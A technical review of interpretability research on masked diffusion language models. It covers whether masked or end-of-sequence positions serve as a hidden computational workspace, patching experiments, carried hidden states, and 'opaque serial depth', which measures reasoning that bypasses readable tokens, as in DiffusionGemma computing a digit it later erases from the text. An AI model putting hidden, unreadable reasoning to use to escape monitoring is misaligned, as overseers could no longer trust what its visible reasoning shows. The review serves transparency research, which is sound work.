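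LLaDA's accuracy fell steadily as Piskorz and colleagues added masks, by up to 23 percentage points in the base model and 27 in the instruction-tuned one. Appending dots instead lowered accuracy by at most 3 and 10 points, so most of the loss came from something specific to masks. The two Dream models lost 6 and 8 points with about 20 extra masks, and dots had a similar effect on them. Piskorz and colleagues think Dream's autoregressive origins may have made it less dependent on mask tokens.

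The unfamiliar input could explain part of the base model's drop in accuracy. With random masking at a rate of 50%, a given run of 20 positions is completely masked about once in a million examples. But instruction tuning regularly trains the model on a visible prompt followed by a masked answer, and the instruction-tuned LLaDA lost even more accuracy.

Because the whole test took place within one pass, it shows that other masked positions can causally affect a target's prediction, but not that they pass on intermediate results. Catruna and Radoi found that small models track how much of the sequence is masked and become less certain as that fraction rises, which could produce a similar effect here. The extra masks also came after the answer, where the model would predict whatever text might follow. Those predictions are unlikely to help it choose an adjective.

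Piskorz and colleagues added 50 masks and measured how sensitive the answer's score was to each token's embedding. In LLaDA-Base, the average normalised gradient was 0.234 for the extra masks and 0.005 for other tokens. In Dream-Base, the figures were 0.282 and 0.005, even though Dream lost much less accuracy. The answer's score can therefore be very sensitive to other masks without a clear effect on accuracy, so gradients alone would be a poor test of workspace use.

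Filling the masks over 40 steps recovered the lost accuracy, especially when the sampler filled the most confident positions first. Fine-tuning also largely fixed the problem. For this, Piskorz and colleagues gave the model the same question and partly masked answer with two different numbers of extra masks, and penalised the difference between its predictions $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_1,p_2)=\frac12\sum_x\lvert p_1(x)-p_2(x)\rvert.$$

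About 1,200 training steps with this penalty made LLaDA much less sensitive to extra masks. Training on correct answers without the penalty did not have a similar effect. The distraction therefore comes from training and is not an inevitable result of the architecture. The penalty teaches the model to ignore how many masks follow the answer, so the extra masks seem to have been of little use on these tasks.

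### End-of-sequence tokens as a hidden scratchpad

Models can apparently also benefit from extra positions filled with end-of-sequence tokens. These tokens mark the end of an answer, and diffusion models often fill unused answer space with them. In *Diffusion LLMs can think EoS-by-EoS*, Breckner and Schuster tested whether LLaDA-1.5, LLaDA2.0-mini and Dream use these tokens for hidden computation. The tasks were addition and subtraction with two to six numbers, tracking objects as they move between boxes, and 4×4 Sudokus with one to twelve empty cells.

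A longer answer space generally raised the models' accuracy up to a point, even though the shortest space was already long enough for the answer. On the box task, eight more tokens let LLaDA-1.5 track about two more operations. But the longer space also came with more denoising steps, so the next experiment kept the number of masks and steps fixed and placed end-of-sequence tokens after the masks.

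In this setting, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream did better on the box task with two end-of-sequence tokens instead of one, but gained little from more. On Sudoku, going from 1 to 128 tokens raised accuracy by 10% for LLaDA-1.5 and 3% for Dream. LLaDA2.0-mini hardly benefited, and with 128 tokens it produced no meaningful output. Its training included attention that prevents each block of text from reading later blocks, which may explain why it made little use of tokens at the end.

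The added tokens are visible, so this experiment concerns a workspace at visible positions. The gains may also have a simpler cause, since an end-of-sequence token marks where the answer has to stop. Breckner and Schuster suggest that the restricted space kept LLaDA-1.5 from listing too many objects, its most common error on the box task.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *VoidPadding*, provide evidence that these tokens act as a length signal. They trained a version of LLaDA on answers padded with end-of-sequence tokens, then masked the whole answer and recorded the model's prediction at each position. The probability of an end-of-sequence token at position $i$ closely matched the share of training answers that had already ended:

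$$q_i(\text{end})\approx\Pr(\text{answer length}\le i-1).$$

If 80% of the training answers had at most 300 tokens, for example, the model would give an end-of-sequence token about 80% probability at position 301. This can greatly reduce accuracy. When LLaDA-8B-Instruct could fill a 512-token answer in any order, it solved only 28.43% of GSM8K problems, often because it filled the end of the space with end-of-sequence tokens first and then cut the answer short. When Liu and colleagues blocked these tokens, its first answer was right 70.66% of the time.

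However, a length signal can't easily explain the patching experiment in *Diffusion LLMs can think EoS-by-EoS*. Breckner and Schuster ran LLaDA-1.5 and Dream on pairs of problems. To make the second problem in each pair, they swapped plus and minus signs for arithmetic, kept the description but asked about a different box for the box task, and used the next puzzle in the dataset for Sudoku. They then replaced the hidden states of 16 end-of-sequence tokens in one run with those from the other, one layer at a time, and generated the whole output in a single pass.

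On arithmetic, the patched LLaDA-1.5 most often gave the correct answer to the other problem. Most of Dream's outputs matched neither answer, but more matched the other problem's answer than the original's. On the box task, both models produced more objects from the other answer than from the original. Since the hidden states came from runs with the same kind of padding, the change must come from information about the problem itself.

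The Sudoku result is harder to interpret. Breckner and Schuster write that the patched outputs were closer to the "uncorrupted answers" than to the other puzzle's answers, and count this as a success. If "uncorrupted" means the original puzzle's output, patching usually failed to transfer the other puzzle's solution.

Even the successful cases may not involve intermediate results. The two versions of a box problem differ only in which box the question names. If the end-of-sequence positions only copy that name, replacing their states could make the model answer about the wrong box, even though it computed the box's contents elsewhere. The first version of the study describes no patch from an unrelated problem for arithmetic or the box task, which would show how much any foreign state disrupts the output. The abstract of the revised version, *Masked diffusion LLMs can use EoS tokens for hidden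 reasoning* (Breckner and Schuster, 2026), makes the more cautious claim that patching raises the relative likelihood of the other answer. It also reports that extra end-of-sequence tokens improve performance on GSM8K and two-step reasoning questions.

How the models learned to use these positions is unclear. Breckner and Schuster state that instruction tuning leaves the padding tokens unmasked. But according to *LLaDA-MoE* (2025), both that model and the original LLaDA mask them in training and include them in the loss. If so, each padding position has its own training target, but the target is always the same token, which gives the network no direct reason to store information about the problem there. The network would have to learn to do so indirectly, through the loss on other positions' predictions.

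### Blocking attention

Blocking attention leaves the number of positions and their numbering unchanged. The usual method sets the chosen attention scores to $-\infty$ before the network converts them into weights, so the blocked positions receive no attention.

To test why LLaDA cuts its answers short, Liu and colleagues blocked attention to each end-of-sequence token once the sampler had written it. The model still wrote some of these tokens at the end of the answer space, but they no longer spread towards the beginning, and the model reached the correct answer. They show this for one prompt. The result supports their account of the length signal, but the blocked positions were no longer masked, so it doesn't test whether masked positions use one another's results.

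The same method could block attention between masked positions in a standard model, but this would also increase the attention weights on visible positions. If 40% of a target position's attention goes to other masks and 60% to everything else, blocking the masks multiplies the remaining weights by $1/0.6\approx1.67$. Every visible position then contributes two thirds more than usual, even if the masks held nothing useful.

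A researcher can avoid this by leaving the attention weights unchanged and replacing only the value vectors at the masked positions with their averages over many puzzles. This removes information about the specific puzzle but keeps the usual amount of attention to masks. In both versions, the researcher must also stop information from passing from masked positions to visible ones, or it could reach the target through them.

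### Patching one cell of a 4×4 Sudoku

The small Sudoku from the beginning is well suited to a patching test, because changing one clue reverses the answer:

```
 ?  .  |  3  4
 .  .  |  .  .
-------+-------
 .  1  |  .  .
 .  .  |  .  .
```

With the 1 in column 2, the second cell of the top row must be 2 and the target must be 1. If that clue changes to 2, the second cell becomes 1 and the target becomes 2.

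The researcher runs the network once on the original puzzle and once on the changed puzzle, before the sampler fills any cells, and saves the hidden states. In a third run, on the original puzzle, the researcher replaces the second cell's hidden state after a chosen block with the one saved from the changed puzzle. The visible tokens stay the same. If the target's prediction moves towards 2, it depends on the second cell's state.

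The prediction may move without crossing over to 2, so it is better to measure the log-odds

$$D=\log\frac{p(\text{target}=2)}{p(\text{target}=1)}$$

and calculate how far the patch moves them after block $\ell$:

$$E(\ell)=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}(\ell)-D_{\text{original}}}{D_{\text{changed}}-D_{\text{original}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it had the same effect as changing the clue. Suppose $D$ is $-4$ on the original puzzle, 4 on the changed one and $-1$ after patching. The model still gives 1 the higher probability, about 73% to 27%, but $E$ is 0.375, so the target responds to the second cell.

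A brief search found no published test that patches a single masked position in a masked diffusion model, and none that blocks attention between masked positions in a trained standard model. Breckner and Schuster's experiment is the closest, but they patched 16 visible positions together.

### Controls and predictions

*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) describes useful controls for patching in language models. One replaces a state with the state from the same input, which should change nothing, to check that the procedure works. Others patch an unrelated part of the input or take the replacement from an unrelated example. The Sudoku test can use similar controls, with a few additions.

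The last cell of row 3 is a good choice for an irrelevant masked cell. It shares no row, column or box with the target, but changing the clue changes its possible values from 2 or 3 to 1 or 3. Its hidden state should therefore differ between the two runs, although predicting the target does not require information from that cell.

The researcher can test for a workspace at visible positions by patching the 3 and the 4 in the top row. These tokens are the same in both puzzles, so any difference in their hidden states must come from other parts of the grid.

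Patching the column-2 clue early would amount to changing the clue, because its token differs between the puzzles. The researcher can instead block the target's attention to the clue throughout the pass. The top row alone allows both 1 and 2, so if the target's prediction depends on attending directly to the clue, the two digits should become about equally likely. If the model still predicts 1, information about the clue must be reaching the target through another position.

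| Explanation | Patch the second cell | Patch the last cell of row 3 | Patch the visible 3 and 4 | Block the target's view of the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow prediction | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | 1 and 2 about equally likely |
| Own-position computation | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | 1 and 2 about equally likely |
| Workspace at the second cell | Moves towards 2 | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 |
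| Workspace at the visible 3 or 4 | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | Moves towards 2 | Stays at 1 |

Repeating the blocking at different layers can separate the first two explanations. If the prediction is shallow, it depends on the target's access to the clue only in the first layer or two, so blocking that access later should have no effect. If the model works through the puzzle in the target's hidden state, it may first narrow the options to 1 and 2 and use the clue several layers later, so late blocking would still affect the prediction.

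The clue's position could also be the workspace, if its hidden state combines the clue with the 3 and the 4. A test could block the clue's position from attending to the 3 and the 4 while still letting the target attend to the clue and the top row. If the prediction became less confident, that would suggest the target was using a result stored at the clue's position.

Patching the second cell and blocking the target's access to the clue at the same time makes the main test more sensitive. After patching, the second cell's state represents a 1 even though its column already contains a 1. A target that normally uses both the second cell and the clue might follow the clue when they conflict, which would hide its use of the second cell. If the target does use the second cell, blocking its access to the clue should move it further towards 2.

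Patching after different blocks shows when the information moves. Before the first block, the second cell has the same hidden state in both runs, since it contains only the mask embedding and the position signal. After the last block, the target can no longer read the second cell. Patching at either point must therefore have no effect on the target. If the model uses the second cell as workspace, the effect should rise and then fall between these points. For example, if the second cell has its digit after block 2 and the target reads it in block 4, patches after blocks 2 and 3 should work best. However, the second cell still reads the original clue after the patch, so later blocks may restore its original digit. Holding the patched state in place for the rest of the pass would prevent this.

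### Telling a computed digit from a copied clue

A positive result would still leave the problem that affects the box experiment. The second cell's state in the changed run may contain a copy of the new clue as well as the digit it implies. The target could read the copied 2 from column 2 and work out its own answer. To separate the two, the replacement state can come from a puzzle that gives the second cell the same digit for different reasons:

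```
 .  .  |  .  .
 2  3  |  .  .
-------+-------
 .  .  |  .  .
 .  4  |  .  .
```

Here the second cell of the top row must be 1, because its box already contains 2 and 3 and its column contains 4. If the target uses the computed 1, patching this state into the original puzzle should move the prediction towards 2. If the target uses the copied clues, the 2 in its box should move the prediction away from 2.

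Finding no effect on this puzzle would mean little, because the target can reach the answer directly from three clues. The test should also include harder puzzles in which the target depends on a chain of other blanks. Patching could also miss an effect if several masked cells hold the same partial result, because patching one of them may change nothing. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that patching one hidden state at a time assumes some independence between the parts of a network. The researcher should therefore also patch masked cells in groups.

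For a six-block network and the 4×4 puzzle's 13 masked cells, testing every cell after every block takes only 78 passes. A 32-block model with 128 masks would need 4,096 passes for each pair of inputs, before testing any groups. A cheaper method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of replacing a state from the gradient:

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta,$$

where $M$ is the output being measured, $a$ is the original state and $\delta$ is the difference between the two states. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that this estimate can be unreliable, mainly because later layers respond to the change in a nonlinear way. The gradient can help choose which positions to test, but a claim about workspace use should rest on actual patches.

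The semi-independent model that He and colleagues trained would provide a check on the procedure. Its masked positions cannot affect one another within a pass, so patching the second cell in this model cannot change the target's prediction.

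## What hidden states carry from one step to the next

Deleting, blocking and patching test what masked positions do for one another within a single denoising step. When the step ends, a standard model discards its hidden states and starts again from the tokens. Several groups have built models that keep part of this computation for the next step. If a model gives better answers when it reuses earlier hidden states, those states may have held useful information that the chosen tokens didn't record.

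In a standard masked diffusion model, every token visible at one step stays visible at the next, so the network could in principle recompute anything the old hidden states contain. Carrying those states forward mainly adds depth. A four-block network that runs for seven steps normally has only four blocks in which to compute anything not yet written as a token, but with carried states it has up to 28. Carrying states forward also removes the main difference between masked diffusion models and the padded looped transformers in Svete and Sabharwal's equivalence, which pass hidden states from one loop to the next.

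More depth could help the model compute at the target's own position just as much as it could help it use other masked positions as a workspace. The same is true of Lee and colleagues' looped network. The model also has to learn to read the carried states, and this training may improve it in other ways or change what the states contain. A fair test therefore compares the model with one that had the same training but did not carry hidden states between steps.

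### Relay on hard Sudokus

*Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* adds a channel, called Relay, at each position. After every pass, the network normalises the hidden state from its last block and adds it to the embedding at the same position in the next pass:

$$h_{k+1}=f_\theta\left(\mathrm{Emb}_\theta(x_k)+R_\theta(h_k)\right),\qquad h_0=0.$$

Here $x_k$ is the partly masked sequence at step $k$, $f_\theta$ is the stack of blocks and $R_\theta$ is the channel. The first block therefore receives each masked position's earlier result, and other positions can read it from that block onwards.

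Training starts from a fully masked grid and runs two consecutive steps. Between them, the training procedure uses the model's confidence to choose which cells to fill, but fills them with the correct digits. The loss at the second step is used to adjust both the weights that produced the first step's hidden states and the weights that process those states, so the network learns to produce states that help one step later.

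Rozonoyer and colleagues tested this on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles, with a four-block network of about 7 million parameters. They compared four versions, each adding one component to the version before it:

| Version | Puzzles solved | Passes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random masking | 20.3% | 13.8 |
| Trained on consecutive steps, nothing carried | 38.7% | 12.5 |
| States carried, no gradient between steps | 58.4% | 7.6 |
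| Full Relay | 62.7% | 7.4 |

The figures are averages over three training runs, each tested on 2,000 puzzles. Training on consecutive steps nearly doubled the solve rate even when the network carried no hidden states between steps, so that version is the right baseline. Carrying hidden states raised the solve rate by 20 percentage points over this baseline and took about 40% fewer passes.

This large gain came without any gradient between steps. The network learned to read the carried states, but the loss directly trained each state only to predict its own position's token. The gain is therefore the best evidence in the Relay experiments that the states a standard model discards contain more than the tokens chosen from them. However, a network trained without the channel may produce different states.

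Letting the later loss train the earlier states added another 4 points, or about 3 in a variant with separate weights for reading and predicting tokens. Standard deviations between runs reached 2.4 and 3.1 points in these comparisons, so this part of the gain is less certain. Training over three or four consecutive steps gave no further improvement, so the network apparently gained nothing from learning to prepare results several steps ahead.

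The solve rates don't show whether a cell benefits from its own carried state or from those of other cells. Rozonoyer and colleagues also tried a cross-attention channel, which gave every cell access to the previous states of the whole grid. In a single run of each design, it solved 46.9% of the puzzles, compared with 65.1% for the simple per-position channel. This gap might mean that a cell mostly continues its own calculation, but it might also arise because the cross-attention channel compressed the states through a narrow bottleneck, which may have removed useful information. Even in the per-position design, ordinary attention lets each cell use the results that other cells carried over.

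Patching could separate these routes. Before a chosen pass, a researcher would replace the carried states at the other masked cells with states from a different puzzle. In another run, they would replace only the target cell's carried state. A strong effect from replacing the other cells' states would suggest that the model uses those cells as a workspace. The test should also cover visible cells, because Relay carries their states too in the Sudoku experiment. It should also fix the unmasking order, which depended on the model's confidence in these experiments.

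### Relay on code

The results on code are weaker. Rozonoyer and colleagues fine-tuned Fast-dLLM v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter diffusion model that generates text in blocks, for 200 training steps on programming and mathematics problems. In this setup, the channel updates a position's carried state only while that position is masked.

| Version | HumanEval | Passes | MBPP | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
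| Original model | 38.4% | 178.1 | 46.8% | 133.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.4% | 130.7 | 43.9% | 84.8 |
| Consecutive steps, nothing carried | 42.7% | 118.4 | 46.6% | 76.6 |
| States carried, no gradient between steps | 38.4% | 104.4 | 43.1% | 80.1 |
| Full Relay | 42.1% | 88.3 | 46.6% | 78.8 |

The main published result is a reduction of up to 32% in inference latency, based on the number of passes Relay needed on HumanEval compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Relay used 25% fewer passes on HumanEval, but no fewer on MBPP, than the version that trained on consecutive steps but carried nothing between them. It didn't improve accuracy on either benchmark, though on stricter versions of the tests it did slightly better for MBPP and slightly worse for HumanEval.

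Without a gradient between steps, carrying states lowered accuracy by about 4 points on HumanEval and 3.5 on MBPP, although the same change had produced the largest gain on Sudoku. The language model had only 200 training steps to learn to use the states, so it may have needed more. The difference could also come from the tasks, since the content of a blank in a program, unlike that of a Sudoku cell, often isn't settled until the model has written the code around it.

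### Cross-step recurrence in LLaDA

Zhong and colleagues carry hidden states forward in much larger models. Their method, Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement, saves the final-block states from the previous step, $M_s$. In the first block of the next step, after ordinary self-attention has produced the states $A_s$, an added cross-attention module reads the saved ones:

$$\tilde A_s=A_s+\alpha\,\mathrm{Attn}\left(A_sW_Q,\;M_sW_K,\;M_sW_V\right)W_O.$$

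The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the connection, and the formula leaves out normalisation. The module lets every position read the saved states at all positions, so the target has direct access to what the other masked positions computed in the previous step. As in the weaker version of Relay, no gradient flows back into the saved states.

They motivate the design partly by measuring how much the final states change between steps. In their ten-problem test on LLaDA, the average cosine similarity from one step to the next was about 0.96 to 0.99. They take this to mean that the old states are a reliable source of context. It also means that the next pass largely reproduces them, so the benefit of carrying them may be a head start rather than new information. (As with their comparison of adjacent layers, a high similarity still leaves room for substantial change.)

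Zhong and colleagues trained the method on 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions. In the main version, they trained the new module together with small additions to LLaDA's attention weights, and in another version they froze LLaDA and trained only the module. With 256 output tokens, the main version raised LLaDA-8B-Base's score on GSM8K from 64.75% to 79.23%, and the module alone raised it to 70.13%.

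The module-only version looks like the most direct test of a standard model's states, because the weights that produce them don't change. But the module adds about 66 million parameters, and Zhong and colleagues trained it for 20,000 steps on worked solutions. It could have taught LLaDA to reason in a better format whatever the saved states contained. Their appendix includes a useful control, in which they fine-tuned LLaDA on the same data for the same number of steps as the main version, without carrying any states:

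| Model and benchmark | Original | Module only | Fine-tuning only | Main version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, GSM8K | 64.75% | 70.13% | 71.34% | 79.23% |
| Base, Countdown | 11.72% | 12.50% | 14.84% | 21.88% |
| Base, SVAMP | 80.33% | 78.33% | 82.33% | 82.67% |
| Instruct, GSM8K | 78.62% | 80.06% | 83.24% | 83.47% |
| Instruct, Countdown | 21.48% | 23.44% | 25.39% | 29.30% |
| Instruct, SVAMP | 86.67% | 88.33% | 88.67% | 89.00% |

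Fine-tuning alone beat the module-only version in all six comparisons. Further training without carried states can therefore produce gains at least as large as the module's, so the module's gains are weak evidence that LLaDA's discarded states hold useful work. A control that gave the module saved states from an unrelated problem would show whether the content of those states matters.

The main version did better than fine-tuning alone in every row, but the margins vary widely. On GSM8K, carrying states raised the Base model's score by 7.9 points and the Instruct model's by 0.2, which is about three of the 1,319 test problems. On Countdown, the gains were 7.0 and 3.9 points, respectively. On SVAMP, both models gained a third of a point.

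Even the larger margins may come partly from the training rather than the carried states. The main version trains on pairs of consecutive steps, and the Relay experiments show that such training can help a great deal even when the network carries nothing between steps. If the fine-tuning control used ordinary random masking, it doesn't account for this effect.

The most striking gain came on Countdown with 128 output tokens, where the main version raised the Instruct model's score from 23.44% to 38.28%. The module alone, with the model frozen, scored 23.05%. These percentages fit a test of 256 problems, on which the main version solved 38 more than the original and the module alone solved one fewer. The frozen model's states therefore gave no measurable benefit here, at least through this module. Fine-tuning probably explains some of the main version's gain, but there is no matching control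 to show how much. At 256 tokens, fine-tuning accounted for only about half of the improvement on Countdown. The rest of the gain may come from states that became useful only after training had adapted the whole network to produce and use them.

### Passing on likely tokens

A final hidden state contains at least the information the output layer needs to predict the position's token. Carried states might help simply because they preserve these predictions, most of which a standard model has to make again at the next step.

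Soft-masked diffusion, a method from Hersche and colleagues, carries only the predictions from one step to the next. Rozonoyer and colleagues describe it as feeding the previous step's output probabilities, or its top few tokens, into the next step's input. If the model predicts that a masked position probably holds a 2, the position starts the next step with that prediction but without the rest of its old hidden state.

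The difference between passing on full hidden states and passing on only token probabilities matters when blanks depend on each other. If two neighbouring cells must hold a 1 and a 2 in either order, separate probabilities for each cell can't record that the digits must differ. A full hidden state could contain that fact, or an intermediate sum that never appears as a token. If full states helped more than probabilities in otherwise identical networks, the states would have to contain information beyond candidate tokens.

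Relay's Sudoku network would be a good place to try this. Its hidden state has 384 numbers per cell, while its prediction for the digit needs only nine probabilities. Training a version that carries only those nine between steps would show how much of the 20-point gain comes from remembering candidates.

### DiffusionGemma has no masks to read

Google's DiffusionGemma also carries its predictions forward, and researchers have studied what it carries in much more detail. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) from Google DeepMind confirms that its unresolved positions hold random tokens, not masks. The model writes in canvases of 256 tokens. At every step, it predicts all the positions, then the sampler keeps the most certain predictions and replaces the rest with new random tokens. Kept tokens can still change in later steps until the canvas is finished.

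Alongside the tokens, the model passes a *self-conditioning vector* for each position. If $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$ and $E_v$ is that token's embedding, the vector is

$$z_i=\mathrm{FFW}\Big(\sum_v p_i(v)\,E_v\Big),$$

where FFW is a small feed-forward network. The model adds $z_i$ to the embedding of whatever token the canvas now holds at that position. At an unresolved position that token is random, so only the vector preserves what the model predicted there.

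DiffusionGemma therefore can't show what a masked position computes, or whether a standard model discards anything valuable. Its diffusion training included these vectors from the start, and they contain a weighted average of token embeddings, not full hidden states. Its method is closest to soft-masking, but with random tokens in place of masks. It still offers evidence on whether a large diffusion model that can pass vectors between steps uses them for reasoning that doesn't appear in the text.

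### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a way to measure how much reasoning a model could do between points that a person can interpret, such as output tokens. They treat the model as a circuit and define its *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through none of those points.

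Standard masked diffusion models pass only tokens between steps, so if every output token counts as interpretable, their opaque depth is that of a single pass, however many steps they take. Relay and cross-step recurrence increase that depth, because each step continues from uninterpreted vectors that the previous step produced.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives upper bounds on this depth for DiffusionGemma and for Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which Google DeepMind made it. Gemma 4's bound is 21,235, while DiffusionGemma's is 608,016 over 48 steps, 28.6 times as high. If the vectors passed between steps count as interpretable, the chain ends at each step and DiffusionGemma's bound falls to 23,571, 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

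The 28.6-fold figure is a worst case. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would reduce the figure to about a third of that. The figure also describes what the architecture allows rather than what the trained model does. Because the measure counts only the length of the chain, it would hardly reflect a workspace within one pass, where many positions compute results in parallel.

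### Keeping only the top tokens

Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors are interpretable by rebuilding each one from its most likely tokens and running the model on programming, mathematics and science benchmarks. The model matched its original scores when they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position. It also did so when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, which leaves at most 33 tokens out of a vocabulary of about 262,000.

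Stricter limits tended to lower the scores. This might mean the vectors contain something important beyond the leading guesses, but the procedure itself could also have caused the drop. Engels and colleagues spread the removed probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which gives the model an input unlike any it saw in training. Other researchers later repeated the test and found that the restricted model often got stuck repeating one token. It did well with only the most likely token at each position when they used twice as many steps and a more cautious sampler.

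These results count against the idea that DiffusionGemma depends on a rich hidden code between steps. They are less informative about whether it could use one, because the model could write out its reasoning before answering, as LLaDA and Dream could in the deletion tests.

Matching the scores with a few tokens also doesn't make the vectors interpretable, because the model could be using those tokens as a code unrelated to their usual meanings. Engels and colleagues therefore compared the likely tokens with the finished text on 800 user prompts. They counted a token as explained if it matched, or was similar in meaning to, the final token at its position or any within ten positions on either side. More than 85% of tokens with a probability above 3% were explained, even at the first steps. The top-eight rule left many more unexplained, especially in late steps, when one token has nearly all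 the probability and the other seven are close to noise.

The categories are broad, since each position can match any of up to 21 final tokens or any of each token's 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space. A comma or a common word will often match by chance. Still, the result fits a simple explanation, that the vectors mostly contain guesses about which words will appear and where.

### Several candidates at once

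A vector built from probabilities can represent more than one guess, and DiffusionGemma uses this. When it predicts that a word will appear but not exactly where, it gives that word some probability at several neighbouring positions, which Engels and colleagues call token smearing. They also found cases in which the model kept two versions of a whole sentence. In one case, the model was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to come before the reasoning. It at first gave probability to both a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and its predictions for the rest of the text were a roughly equal mixture of two copies, one shifted by one position.

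By the next step the model had settled on one digit and answered 9, which it changed to 8 over the following three steps as it filled in the reasoning. (Nine would be right if 400 itself counted.) Engels and colleagues think the mixture helped with spacing, and report no convincing case of the model holding two complete sequences with quite different meanings.

Other researchers ran follow-up experiments to find tasks in which the less likely candidates affect the outcome. In one task, the model had to give a letter and then the letter three places later in the alphabet, and it typically gave G and J. The researchers raised the probability of H at the first letter's position but kept G the most likely. One step later, the model's prediction for the second letter changed from J to K. When they raised the probabilities of several first letters at once, the probabilities of the matching second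 letters rose together more often than chance would predict. They found no significant effect for multiplication or absolute value tasks.

The same researchers found a case in which the model used a minority candidate on its own. While writing a word-by-word palindrome, it started with a phrase about falling leaves and then switched to "All for one and one for all". The second phrase had been gaining probability in the background, and the switch didn't happen when the researchers removed its words from the vectors, so keeping only the top token would have hurt here. The researchers conclude that even in such cases the vectors hold several readable candidates at once, and they found no sign of a complex calculation that is not visible in the probabilities.

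The letter experiment comes closest in this literature to patching one cell of a Sudoku. A candidate that the sampler had not chosen at one position changed the prediction at another, and this kind of causal dependence defines workspace use. But the model received that candidate through a channel between steps that standard masked diffusion models lack.

### Reasoning that the finished text leaves out

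The finished text can leave out some of the reasoning even when the vectors are readable. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, writing "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model needs the actual number to calculate the next terms. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, filled in the later terms, and replaced the 3 with "Gold" once they had stabilised, so the digit didn't appear in the finished text.

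Engels and colleagues describe the 3 as causally necessary. This is plausible, but the evidence they present is the order in which the predictions appeared. Changing the 3 at an intermediate step and watching the later terms would test it directly. A standard masked diffusion model couldn't write the 3 and later replace it, because its tokens stay once the sampler has placed them. It would have to represent the 3 in the hidden state of a masked position and recompute it at each step, or fill in the later terms without ever writing the 3.

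In this example, a log of the model's predictions at each step still shows the digit, but not which positions the model used to compute which others. In a summary of their work, Engels, McDougall and colleagues consider the variables that DiffusionGemma passes between steps largely interpretable, but its algorithms harder to follow than those of an autoregressive model, since any token in the canvas can influence any other.

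Other tests measured how well an observer could infer facts about a model's behaviour from its written reasoning and answer, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced it. DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4. However, its responses in these tests ran over many canvases, and only finished text passes from one canvas to the next. The tests therefore provide little evidence about problems short enough to solve within one 256-token canvas, where all the reasoning could take place between denoising steps.
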